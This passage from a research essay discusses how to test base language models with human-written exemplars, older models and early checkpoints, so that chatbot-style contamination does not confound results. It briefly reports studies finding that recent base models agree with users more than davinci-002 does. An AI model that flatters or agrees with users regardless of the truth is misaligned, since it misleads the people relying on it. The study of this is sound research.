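The simplest remedy is to have people write the exemplars, as Askell and colleagues did in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Human authorship is no longer enough, because people who use assistants every day may imitate them without meaning to, and URIAL's exemplars were deliberately written in an assistant's style. Questions and answers published before November 2022, such as those from advice columns or library help desks, would be safer. They would also show the base model a helpful person rather than a chatbot, so researchers should expect fewer disclaimers about being an AI.

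Researchers have also tried older base models, which are less likely to have trained on text from assistants. *Base LLMs refuse too* used LLaMA 1 for this reason. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, included OpenAI's davinci-002 because newer base models such as Llama and Mistral may have trained on the output of other models. They compare it to "pre-nuclear steel", made before atomic tests contaminated new metal, though they call it only "relatively" clean. Each model continued the first 500 words of a text written by a person, so the base model's prompt contained no assistant text either. They were studying writing style, not assistant behavior, but the same precautions would work for both.

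Older models are also weaker, so if davinci-002 gives worse answers than a recent base model with the same prompt, it may know less about chatbots or be less capable in general. Nostalgebraist found that davinci-002 agreed with users barely more often than chance, while Yang and colleagues found clear agreement in recent base models. This is consistent with newer models having learned agreeableness from chatbots, but the two studies used different models, questions and scoring.

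An earlier checkpoint of the same model is a closer match. For example, Huang and Cai compare Olmo-3-7B checkpoints from before and after developers added instruction data, which share the same design and most of their training. The first stage of pretraining may still contain chatbot text from the web, so using an earlier checkpoint removes only the material that developers added later.

A test of the prompt would compare exemplars that differ only in their author. Huang and colleagues came fairly close when they replaced URIAL's answers with GPT-4's. Llama-2-7B's scores fell, so exemplars written by a tuned model are not necessarily better than ones a person wrote to imitate such a model. But the answers also differed in content, since one of GPT-4's lacked an explicit refusal, and both sets were in the style of an assistant.

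A stricter version would start with answers people wrote before 2022 and have a tuned model rewrite them, keeping the same facts, order, length and refusals. The base model's prompt would contain the originals in one run and the rewrites in another. The originals should come from several people, so that one writer's habits aren't mistaken for a general difference between people and models. Scoring should rely on human graders or tests with checkable answers, because a tuned model judge might favor the rewritten style and bring post-training back into the comparison.
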